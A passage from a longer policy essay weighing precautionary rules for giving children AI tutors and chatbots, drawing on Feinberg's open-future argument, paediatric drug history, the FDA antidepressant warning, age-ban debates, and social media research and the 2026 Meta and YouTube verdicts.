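Critics say the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version, that regulators may act without decisive evidence of harm, which hardly anyone disputes. The strong version requires precaution against any plausible serious threat. Since restrictions can also do serious harm, this version can forbid both a product and a ban on it.

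Steel tries to escape this dilemma by requiring consistency. Each version of his principle combines a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a recommended precaution. A regulator may not use a version to justify a precaution if the same version also recommends against it. Steel also requires efficiency, which means preferring the least costly of the precautions that pass. These two requirements make up his account of proportionality. He adds an overarching rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious.

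The precautionary rule "if a policy might cause a child lasting harm, do not adopt it" rules out releasing the tutor, because the tutor might make children dependent. The rule also rules out withholding the tutor, because the girl might never catch up, so it fails the consistency test and cannot justify a ban.

The usual remedy is to ask for more evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would have the regulator set a safety target and use the least demanding level of evidence that gives consistent advice. Suppose the target is that every child leaves school with basic mathematics and the ability to work alone, and the regulator requires some scientific evidence of harm. If studies show that children like the girl usually stay behind, while the case against the tutor is only a plausible story, then under this standard precaution counts against withholding the tutor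 but not against releasing it.

That result is troubling because researchers have had decades to study children who fall behind and no time to study the tutor, so a demand for evidence of harm tends to favour the new product. Steel's overarching rule partly corrects this by forbidding the use of uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing about the tutor's risks. But it equally forbids a regulator from citing uncertainty about the tutor's benefits year after year while children fall further behind.

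Proportionality is most useful when it leads people to look for a third option. Suppose a school offers the tutor for two supervised hours a week, and the girl must attempt each problem before it will help. She might score 0 if the tutor is safe and −3 if it is harmful, since she would still learn some mathematics and suffer less damage. This option has the best worst case, and its greatest regret is 2, compared with 5 for full release and 6 for withholding, so maximin and minimax regret now both favor it. This agreement is fragile. If supervised use of a harmful tutor scored −5, maximin would again favor withholding the tutor, while minimax regret would still favor supervision.

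### The right to an open future

These rules weigh a child's gains and losses but barely address what anyone owes her. In his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have rights that adults must hold in trust for them, which he together called the child's right to an open future. A two-month-old cannot yet use the right to walk down a public street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated it. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a later work with nearly the same title, explains that the trustee protects these rights partly against children themselves. A 12-year-old's enthusiasm for the tutor would therefore not settle whether she should have it.

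The right is a reason to avoid damaging abilities that a child will need to make her own choices later, and also a reason not to deprive her of an education. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, warned that a child kept out of school might be "forever barred" from the wider modern world. A girl who never catches up in mathematics may likewise be shut out of engineering and medicine.

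Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that Feinberg's right cannot settle such questions. On a strong reading, it would protect every option the child could choose as an adult, which would forbid ordinary decisions. In one of Millum's examples, a mother takes a job in another city, and her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one less foreign language. She has closed some of his options but has hardly violated his rights. Every upbringing closes some options, because a child can't spend the same hour on both the violin and football.

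Millum also finds a gap in Feinberg's argument. Respecting autonomy means respecting what autonomous people decide now, and a young child is not yet autonomous. Her future right to make a choice does not by itself show that nobody may make it for her today. A moderate right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but another moral argument is needed to establish which options matter. In *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that the justified claims rest on children's interests and on other, uncontroversial rights.

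This criticism of Feinberg's derivation is convincing, but Millum's distinction between capacities, such as the ability to reason about what to do, and particular skills and options is still useful for the decision about the tutor. Philosophers broadly agree that children have a claim to develop the capacities they will need as adults. A tutor that steered a pupil towards statistics instead of geometry would close an option, as any teacher might. The case for precaution is much stronger if the tutor would leave her unable to think through an unfamiliar problem, because that would damage a capacity. The same distinction applies to withholding the tutor, since missing a course in computer animation is a smaller loss than never learning to read well.

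### Children left out of drug trials

Medicine has long protected children by leaving them out of research. In 1968 the American paediatrician Harry Shirkey called them "therapeutic orphans". Drug companies tested new medicines on adults, and many labels then said the medicine had not been shown to be safe for children. But doctors still had to treat sick children, so they often guessed a dose from the adult one.

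Such guesses had already gone badly wrong with the antibiotic chloramphenicol. In the 1950s hospitals gave it to premature babies to prevent infection. In 1959 Burns, Hodgman and Cass reported a comparison of four groups of about 30 babies each at a Los Angeles hospital. About 60% of the babies who received chloramphenicol died, as did 68% of those who received it with two other antibiotics. Among babies who received no antibiotic, or only the other two, just under 20% died. A newborn's liver clears chloramphenicol much more slowly than an adult's, so the drug had built up to toxic levels.

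Treating children without good data remained common long afterwards. In a 2000 study, Sharon Conroy and colleagues surveyed children's wards in five European hospitals. Of 2,262 prescriptions, 46% were for unlicensed medicines or for uses outside the licence, and 67% of the 624 children received at least one of these. Such prescriptions are often sensible, and the survey did not measure harm. In an earlier British study, Sean Turner and colleagues found adverse reactions to 6% of such prescriptions, compared with 3.9% of licensed ones. Some of that difference may be because the children who received them were sicker.

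In 1997, the United States began giving companies six more months of market exclusivity for drugs they tested in children. A 2003 law allowed regulators to require paediatric trials. The new studies showed, for example, that children aged three and four need more of the epilepsy drug gabapentin per kilogram of body weight than older children.

Excluding children from research and excluding them from use are separate decisions, and the worst combination is to exclude them from research but not from use. If 12-year-olds use the adult version of an AI tutor on a parent's account, they bear its risks and nobody learns from their experience. The comparison with medicine is closest when a child has a serious difficulty and no other help, because most pupils need a chatbot far less urgently than a baby with an infection needs treatment.

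### The antidepressant warning

In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered its strongest type of warning for antidepressants, stating that the drugs increased suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents. Tarek Hammad and colleagues at the agency had combined 24 placebo-controlled trials with about 4,600 young patients. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4% of patients on an antidepressant and 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide, and the trials lasted only weeks or months.

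The drugs also helped some patients. In 2007 Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues combined a larger set of trials. Among young people with depression, 61% improved on an antidepressant and 50% on a placebo, while suicidal thoughts or attempts were roughly one percentage point more common on the drug. For every thousand patients treated, about 110 more would improve and about ten more would have suicidal thoughts or attempts. The two outcomes are hard to compare, and short trials provide little evidence about what happens after a year.

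Treatment fell after the warning. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) studied 11 American health plans with about 1.1 million adolescents. In the second year after the warning, antidepressant use was 31% lower among adolescents than projected from earlier trends, and 14.5% lower among older adults, whom the warning did not cover. Anne Libby and colleagues examined insurance records and found no significant rise in psychotherapy or other treatments to make up for the missing prescriptions.

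It is much less certain whether the warning led to more suicides. Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that the suicide rate among young Americans rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, and linked the rise to fewer prescriptions. Critics replied that most of the fall in prescriptions came after 2004 and that youth suicides fell in 2005, and this timing seriously weakens the claim.

Lu and colleagues found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a sign of suicide attempts, were about 22% higher than expected among adolescents, but they found no change in suicide deaths. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected that this measure misses most attempts and includes some accidental poisonings, and that more direct measures showed no increase. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the research, relying on the 11 studies with the strongest designs, and concluded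 that the warnings had reduced care and increased both poisonings and suicide deaths. Soumerai and Lu had worked together on the 2014 study, so the review is not a fully independent check. Studies of this kind also depend on the assumption that earlier trends would have continued without the warnings, which is hard to verify because national suicide rates are so changeable.

There is good evidence that the warning reduced treatment, and weaker evidence that it led to deaths. Even so, the episode is a strong argument against treating restriction as safe by default. The FDA had evidence of a real risk from randomised trials, and it issued a warning rather than a ban. The warning still affected people outside the intended group, and other care did not replace the lost treatment. A regulator who keeps a tutor from 12-year-olds should therefore find out what those children use instead.

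### The case against broad age bans

Ambrose (2026) makes the innovation argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and violence show a need for rules, but opposes banning chatbots for all minors because a ban removes the benefits along with the risks. Ambrose also argues that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that makes compliance difficult without protecting children well. Ambrose prefers targeted safeguards, more research and better parental controls.

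Parental controls let families make different choices for different children. The girl's parents could allow a mathematics tutor and block a companion. But controls work best for children whose parents have the time and knowledge to use them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related point when he signed a set of child safety laws in September 2026, saying that parents "can't compete with the engineering" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Strong default protections would at least cover children whose parents never open the settings.

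Age bans also affect adults, because a company cannot exclude children without some way of telling who is a child. Age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, may require everyone to hand over personal information. Ambrose instead proposes a "child flag" that parents would set once on a device and that apps and websites would have to check. This would protect privacy better, but the flag is optional, and it would miss children whose parents do not set it or who use someone else's device.

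Civil liberties groups object that broad restrictions cut young people off from information. One of California's new laws requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, for users under 16 or keep those users out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Governor Newsom to veto it. According to Lecher, the group argued that the definition is so broad that the law would amount to a full ban and deprive young people of "essential information and experiences". The law's supporters can reply that companies may keep their younger users if they remove those features. The strength of that reply depends on whether companies find it worthwhile to build a version without them.

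California's new, narrower chatbot law limits how long minors can spend with chatbots, requires built-in mental health resources, and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supports the law, saying it combines strong protections with continued access. Ambrose would leave time limits to parents. A time limit written for companion chatbots could also stop a pupil halfway through her homework, so a good rule would distinguish between uses.

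American free speech law treats unknown odds in nearly the opposite way from some precautionary principles. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had no proof that the games caused harm, and the Court held that the state bore "the risk of uncertainty" and that ambiguous evidence was not enough. By contrast, the Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this gives the proponent a reason to gather evidence, whereas a company that may sell its product until someone proves harm has a reason not to look for evidence.

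The Court's rule guards against governments that suppress speech by imagining harms. But if a harm took ten years to appear, the rule would let a whole generation use the product before then. Some philosophers propose sharing the burden by requiring regulators to show some evidence of a threat and companies to provide information about the product. This suits the tutor fairly well, because the company controls the records of how children use it.

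An age limit is also a crude measure of maturity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* gives the objection that someone a month short of 18 hardly differs from someone a month past it. The usual reply is that testing everyone's competence would be expensive, open to bias and easy to abuse, so some age limit is necessary, though it can differ between activities. A harder objection is that children may become competent partly by being allowed to choose. If so, a 16-year-old who has never used a chatbot may be less ready for one than a 16-year-old who has already used one with guidance, and a strict ban would contribute to the immaturity used to justify it.

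### When precaution still favours one side

Admitting children and keeping them out can both do lasting harm, so a general preference for safety is not enough to choose between them. Sunstein (2024) concludes that maximin, the rule of picking the option with the least bad worst case, makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case does not mean giving up too much. Checking these conditions requires rough values for the outcomes but not their probabilities.

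A close substitute can make withholding the AI tutor the better choice. If the girl could have a good human tutor instead, withholding the AI one might score 1 in both columns of the original table. Withholding would then be best under both maximin and minimax regret, and release would be better on average only if the chance of lasting harm were below 10%. But the human tutor has to be available to her in practice. Psychotherapy existed as an alternative when the antidepressant warning was issued, but Libby and colleagues found no significant increase in its use afterwards.

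A short delay also strengthens the case for caution if it can show whether the tutor is harmful. Suppose a school waits one term. The delay lowers the girl's score by 1 point if the tutor proves safe, and she never uses it if it proves harmful. Waiting then scores 1 or −4, compared with 2 or −8 for immediate release, so waiting is the better choice under both rules. One term is long enough to let some pupils use the tutor, take it away and test whether they can still solve problems alone, but it is much too short to find out whether they will avoid difficult work at 25.

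Precaution can favour either withholding a product from a child or providing it, depending on which choice has the more serious worst case. A companion offered to a 12-year-old who already has good friends might damage an important ability, while going without it would probably do her little harm, so precaution favours keeping it from her. For a 12-year-old who can barely read and has no other help, withholding a supervised reading tutor may have the more serious worst case. Precaution then favours giving him the tutor, with close monitoring, but a single age limit would treat both children the same way.

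## What social media's release showed about adolescents

A regulator who wants to treat children differently needs to know which of them a product harms. Researchers have had about twenty years to find this out for social media, and the answer is still incomplete. The history of social media is an unusually full record of the first three steps of deploy-and-correct (release, observation and attribution). Companies released their products to nearly a whole generation of adolescents, scientists tried to measure the effects, and courts have begun to assign responsibility.

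### From release to verdict

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, admitted high-school students in September 2005 and, a year later, opened to anyone aged 13 or over. A Pew survey from late 2006 found that 55% of American internet users aged 12 to 17 were already on a social networking site. *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* (Livingstone and Sylwander, 2025) reports that at least 92% of British children aged 12 to 17 use social media, as do 63% of those aged 8 to 11, although most platforms set a minimum age of 13.

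One of the first warnings came in 2011, when the American Academy of Pediatrics alerted doctors to "Facebook depression", a proposed condition that hardly anyone had studied. In 2019 researchers at Facebook told colleagues that Instagram, which the company owns, was making some girls feel worse about their bodies. The public learned of this in 2021. Two influential studies appeared in 2022, one on the ages at which social media might do most harm and one on what happened when Facebook reached American colleges. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General said in an advisory that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. Seven months later, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

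The table follows someone who turned 13 in October 2006, just after Facebook opened to the public.

| Event | Date | Age by then |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatricians' first warning | March 2011 | 17 |
| Internal finding about girls' body image | 2019 | 25 |
| Publication of the internal research | September 2021 | 27 |
| Study of links at each age | March 2022 | 28 |
| Study of Facebook's arrival at colleges | November 2022 | 29 |
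| Surgeon General's advisory | May 2023 | 29 |
| First jury verdicts | March 2026 | 32 |

In the 16 years between Facebook's public opening and the college study, about 4 million Americans turned 13 each year. That delay is more than twice the seven years in the earlier calculation. The college study detected harm that had appeared within a few years, so most of the delay was not due to the harm being slow to appear.

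### A release that left a comparison behind

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's expansion from one college to the next. They combined the dates it opened at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health between 2000 and 2008. If Facebook harmed students, their reported health should have worsened at colleges that had just received it, compared with colleges that did not yet have it.

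This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed differences between colleges and any change that affects them all equally, such as a recession. It assumes, though nobody can check this directly, that mental health at the early and late colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health among students rose by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues put this at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. An increase of that size would mean that 27 students in every hundred had depression instead of 25. The effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years the researchers could observe, and it was strongest among students already at higher risk of mental illness.

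They argue that Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more.

About 85% of students at the connected colleges had joined Facebook by September 2005, so the comparison is between whole communities. It includes any harm to the few who stayed off Facebook while their friends were on it, which a comparison of users and non-users would miss.

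The main weakness is the order in which colleges got Facebook. It began with Harvard and other elite universities and reached community colleges last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the estimated effect. Groups that differ this much at the start may well change differently for reasons unrelated to Facebook. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

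Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had the longest exposure and probably the most vulnerable students, so the estimate should be smaller without it. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. This comparison does not require the disputed assumption, and it also showed harm. On balance, the evidence that early Facebook harmed some students is fairly good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

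The paper appeared 14 years after its last survey responses, which date from spring 2008. One reason for the delay is that outsiders had to assemble the evidence. Facebook knew when it had opened at each college, but Braghieri and colleagues had to work out the dates for 675 colleges from archived copies of its home page. Statistical methods also improved over that time. Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who thinks that someone doing the same study five years earlier would have found no effect.

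Facebook staggered its release because it had few servers, wanted to seem exclusive and wanted users to know one another offline. If it had instead chosen the order of colleges at random and paid for a survey, it could have had stronger evidence of its effects on students by about 2008. Randomizing the order would have had some commercial cost, since Facebook hurried to colleges where rivals were appearing, but it need not have slowed the release overall.

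Even a perfect version of this study would provide only limited evidence about 13-year-olds today, because its students were adults and the Facebook they joined had no feed of posts or general photo sharing.

### Paying people to stop

Experimenters can avoid comparing unlike colleges by randomly choosing who gives up social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, run before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account.

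At the end, people who had left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041. The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes the researchers examined. By comparison, the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations.

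Effects this small explain why earlier experiments produced conflicting results. By the formula given earlier, a study needs about 9,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.041 reliably, and the largest previous experiment had only about a twentieth as many participants as this one.

Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run the study, and several of its employees are co-authors, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text. A more serious limitation is that every participant was at least 18. The Instagram benefit seemed to come mainly from women aged 18 to 24, which might suggest a larger effect on teenage girls, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

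Instagram users spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment measured the effect of replacing Instagram with other phone use, not with friends or sleep. Participants also stopped using the app while their friends continued. A teenager whose whole class gave up Instagram might benefit much more, or might miss it less.

Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had not run an experiment, using the standard methods for survey data. The answers were wrong in directions they could not have predicted. This is a reason for caution about research on minors, nearly all of which uses surveys.

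### Links at different ages

Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, investigated whether social media affects people more at some ages than at others. They first compared people of different ages in two British surveys with 84,011 participants aged 10 to 80. Heavy use was most strongly linked to low life satisfaction in adolescence, and between ages 12 and 15 the link was clearly stronger for girls than for boys. But comparing different people cannot show whether heavy use comes before or after unhappiness.

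Researchers followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21 for up to seven years between 2011 and 2018. Each year, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They also estimated their daily time on social media, choosing from five categories that ranged from none to seven or more hours.

The researchers compared each person with herself over time. A shy girl may be less satisfied than her classmates every year and also spend more time online every year, without either causing the other. Their model removes such stable differences by estimating each person's usual level, and it also adjusts for the normal changes at each age. The age adjustment is important because satisfaction falls during adolescence for nearly everyone, as *Trajectories of adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) showed with British and German data.

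Let u be the amount by which a person's use in one year is above or below what the model expects for her, and let s be the same for her satisfaction. In simplified form, the model is

s(next year) = a × s(this year) + b × u(this year) + unexplained change

u(next year) = c × u(this year) + d × s(this year) + unexplained change

Here b is the link from social media use to later satisfaction, and d is the link from satisfaction to later social media use. Letting b differ by age and sex gave 22 estimates. The table shows them in standardised form, with the statistically significant ones in bold.

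| Age | Girls and women | Boys and men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 11 | **−0.09** | −0.04 |
| 12 | **−0.12** | 0.01 |
| 13 | **−0.07** | −0.04 |
| 14 | −0.04 | **−0.10** |
| 15 | 0.01 | **−0.12** |
| 16 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 19 | **−0.13** | **−0.13** |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

When a 12-year-old girl used social media one category more than usual, such as four to six hours a day instead of one to three, her predicted satisfaction at 13 was 0.14 points lower, a small change on a seven-point scale. Adolescents who were less satisfied than usual one year also used social media slightly more the next. This reverse link was smaller still, between −0.02 and −0.03 in standardised form, and did not vary by age or sex.

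Running 22 tests at the 5% level should produce about one significant result by chance. Seven significant results, all negative, are hard to attribute to chance, and a formal model comparison also strongly favoured letting the link vary. The exact ages are less certain. Under a strict correction for 22 tests, only four estimates remain significant: those for girls at 12, boys at 15 and both sexes at 19. The estimates for girls at 13 and 14 are also too close to show a change between those ages.

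Orben and colleagues suggest that puberty explains the windows before age 19, because girls reach puberty sooner than boys. They suspect that the window at 19 reflects a change in circumstances, such as leaving home. They had no data to test either idea. If they are right about 19, a period of stronger effects need not reflect a stage of brain development.

The results show causation only under demanding assumptions, which the researchers list. The most doubtful is that no passing event affects both use and satisfaction. If a girl's best friend moves away when she is 12, she may spend more time online that year and be less happy the next, and her unhappiness would appear in the model as an effect of social media. Participants also estimated their own hours of use. For most of the study, the question was about chatting with friends on sites such as Bebo, Facebook and MySpace, which is quite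 different from watching videos chosen by an algorithm.

A link between social media use and lower satisfaction a year later cannot show that the harm is permanent. A girl whose satisfaction dips at 13 may have recovered by 14. The within-person model is also poorly suited to detecting permanent harm. If heavy use at nine had lowered a girl's satisfaction for good, the model would count the loss as part of her usual level and remove it. Researchers would have to follow heavy users into adulthood, after they had cut back, to find permanent harm.

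The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *scientists find that the impact of social media on wellbeing varies* (2022) stresses that the study cannot identify which individuals are at risk. The researchers said identifying them would require both objective records of behaviour and measurements of development. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, they asked companies to share their data and governments to compel any that refused.

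### Attempts to find the same pattern

Nobody appears to have reproduced the exact windows. The closest test is an American study that used the same kind of model, *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025). It followed 11,876 children who were 9 or 10 when they joined between 2016 and 2018. Over three years, their average daily social media use rose from 7 minutes to 73.

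Use in the first year did not predict symptoms of depression in the second. In the next two intervals, children who used social media more than was usual for them had more symptoms a year later, with standardised coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09. Symptoms did not predict later use. The sizes are similar to those in the British study, but parents reported the symptoms, so a gloomy child's answers could not affect both measurements. Nagata and colleagues did not test whether boys and girls were sensitive at different ages. Some of the later interviews took place during the pandemic, which could have increased both screen time and depression in the children it affected most.

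The results imply that the added symptoms fade quickly. Only about 27% of an unusual rise in symptoms carried over to the following year, so an increase of 0.09 would shrink to about 0.02 a year later. This is not strong evidence of recovery, because the model again counts any long-standing difference as part of the child's usual level.

Other long-term studies have reached different results. Nagata and colleagues describe an Australian study of 10- to 17-year-olds that found no link in either direction. In a Dutch study, compulsive use predicted worse mental health a year later, but frequent use did not. Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, cite a study of more than 12,000 Icelandic adolescents that linked social media to later depression and anxiety, and an eight-year study that found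 no such link within individuals. Colasante and colleagues conclude that effects over months or years are small or absent.

An average association near zero between social media use and well-being can hide large differences between adolescents. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues questioned Dutch teenagers aged 13 to 15 six times a day for three weeks. Browsing social media preceded lower well-being for only about 20% of them.

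Sensitivity to approval may be one reason age matters. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 1.6 million Instagram posts to estimate how strongly the likes on one post affected how soon a user posted again. Adolescents were 44% more sensitive than adults in their thirties, but individuals varied so much that a randomly chosen adolescent would be more sensitive than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time. In a separate experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood about twice as much as adults'. The experiment measured mood only over minutes, so it doesn't show whether the effects last.

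Most of this research concerns mood, but the harm in the opening case was a loss of the ability to make friends. The evidence on that harm is fairly reassuring. *The new social landscape*, a study of Norwegian children from age 10 to 18, reports that those who increased their social media use later spent more time with friends in person, and that their social skills developed no differently on average. Among adolescents with high social anxiety, however, more use predicted a decline in social skills. A chatbot companion might have quite different effects because, unlike social media, it does not connect its users with other people.

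The link seems weaker in adults. *Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being* reports that, in a representative sample, an extra hour of daily use predicted a drop of only 0.002 points in life satisfaction a year later. Life satisfaction predicted later use more strongly. The weaker link in adults fits the idea that adolescents are more sensitive, though differences in surveys and models make exact comparisons unreliable.

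### The dispute over the rise in teenage distress

In 2021, 42% of American adolescents reported persistent sadness or hopelessness, up from 28% in 2011. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media for much of this increase. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) describes a "great rewiring" of childhood between 2010 and 2015, when teenagers moved much of their social life onto phones.

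Twenge and Haidt rely heavily on timing. Distress began to rise in several countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread, and it rose most among girls, who use social media more. They argue that other explanations, such as the financial crisis, fit the dates and countries less well. They also think studies of individuals miss much of the harm. When a whole class socialises online, a girl who stays away is left out, so she may be no happier than her friends who take part.

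The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* and argued that the science does not support its central claim. Many products and habits changed in the same years, and adolescents who already have difficulties may turn to social media more. She also worries that blaming phones will distract governments from other causes of distress and from the shortage of treatment.

Andrew Przybylski and Amy Orben have argued since 2019 that the links are too small to justify such alarm. In surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, they found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Twenge and Haidt replied that this analysis combined social media with television and other activities, and boys with girls. When they examined social media and girls separately, they found considerably stronger links. In *Windows of Developmental Sensitivity to Social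 Media* (2024), Przybylski and Orben still describe the correlation as very small and the experimental results as mixed.

Researchers also disagree about how to read the experiments. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them and found that reducing social media had an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that some of those experiments lasted less than a week, so heavy users might still have been missing their phones when they ended. The objection is reasonable, but it does not establish that longer experiments would show a large benefit.

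Allcott and colleagues cite a measure on which young people's emotional health fell by 0.37 standard deviations from 2008 to 2022. The Instagram effect they measured is about a ninth of that decline, and the Facebook effect in the college study is less than a quarter. These fractions are rough because the figures come from different measures and mostly from adults. Still, social media could explain most of the decline only if its effects on whole groups, on younger adolescents or over many years were much larger than any that researchers have measured directly.

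Haidt and Twenge think those effects are probably larger. Their critics want to see them demonstrated first. Neither side has the decisive evidence, which would come from experiments on whole schools or communities of adolescents over several years. Among recent reviewers, Livingstone and Sylwander call the research inconclusive, and Garg, Siriudomsait and Chidiac (2026), in *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development*, describe it as largely correlational, with small average effects and substantial differences between individuals. Garg and colleagues nevertheless recommend weaker personalisation and less visible likes for younger users.

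The evidence best supports the view that social media does modest harm on average, and probably more to a minority of adolescents and at some ages. It does not show that social media caused most of the rise in distress. Very little of it bears on whether the harm is permanent.

### What the companies knew

While outside researchers worked from surveys, companies could observe behaviour directly and experiment on their own users. Much of what the public knows about the companies' research comes from leaks and lawsuits.

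In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A 2019 slide included the sentence "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." That figure covered only teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% of whom said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that on 11 other problems, including loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. All these findings rely on teenagers' own explanations of their feelings and lack a comparison group, so they are weak evidence that Instagram caused either harm or benefit, but they were enough to justify a proper experiment.

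According to a court filing by American school districts that became public in November 2025, Meta began Project Mercury in 2020, working with the survey company Nielsen to study people who gave up Facebook. Those who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then ended the project and dismissed the results as tainted by negative media coverage, although some of its staff defended them. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed, since people who expected to feel better without Facebook might report that they did.

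Such experiments do have that problem, but the usual remedy is a better design. Meta took part in a better-designed experiment with Allcott and colleagues the same year, and gave up any power to block their results. The effect they found for Facebook was in the same direction as Project Mercury's. The results became public in April 2025, more than four years after the experiment ended, and concerned only adults.

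The same filing alleges that in 2019 Instagram staff recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default, and that a growth team estimated the change would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Instagram made new accounts private for under-16s in 2021 and extended the setting to all teenagers in 2024, when someone who had been 13 in 2019 was about 18.

The districts' lawyers chose these documents to win a case, and the full record might look better for Meta. But if the account of the privacy setting is accurate, Instagram was slow to change it even though the company did not need to prove lasting harm first. It could see the risk of contact from strangers and knew how to reduce it. Deploy-and-correct depends on the company wanting to act on what it learns, and here the fix would have reduced its number of users.

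### The 2026 verdicts

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first case of its kind to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies filed appeals in July.

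Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but it doesn't establish how social media affects adolescents in general. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not for one person, and a product can seriously harm one vulnerable girl even if it has no effect on the average user.

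Courts can miss a widespread harm when each victim's claim is weak, much as doctors overlooked the infertility that DES caused. If Facebook raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, it caused two of every 27 cases. On those figures alone, the chance that it caused any particular student's depression is about 7%, far too low to win a lawsuit. Across a million students, the same effect would mean 20,000 extra cases.

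A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had misrepresented the safety of Facebook and Instagram and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm. The case was largely about what Meta had told the public. A company can mislead parents about a risk whose size scientists still dispute, so this verdict too is poor evidence of how much harm the average user suffered.

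A second ruling in New Mexico came closer to a finding about the population. Moon (2026) reports in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* that in August, after a further phase of the trial, a judge held that Meta was a public nuisance. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), the judge concluded that the company had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis. Meta said it would appeal. The ruling is a serious judgment on the evidence presented at trial, but it does not resolve the dispute between Haidt and his critics, because Meta could have contributed to the crisis by causing either a small or a large part of it.

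The two New Mexico judgments total $942 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the company earns that much in less than six days. Investors seemed unconcerned. If thousands of other plaintiffs win, the total could become large enough to affect how companies design products for teenagers, but any redesign would come two decades after the companies first released those products.

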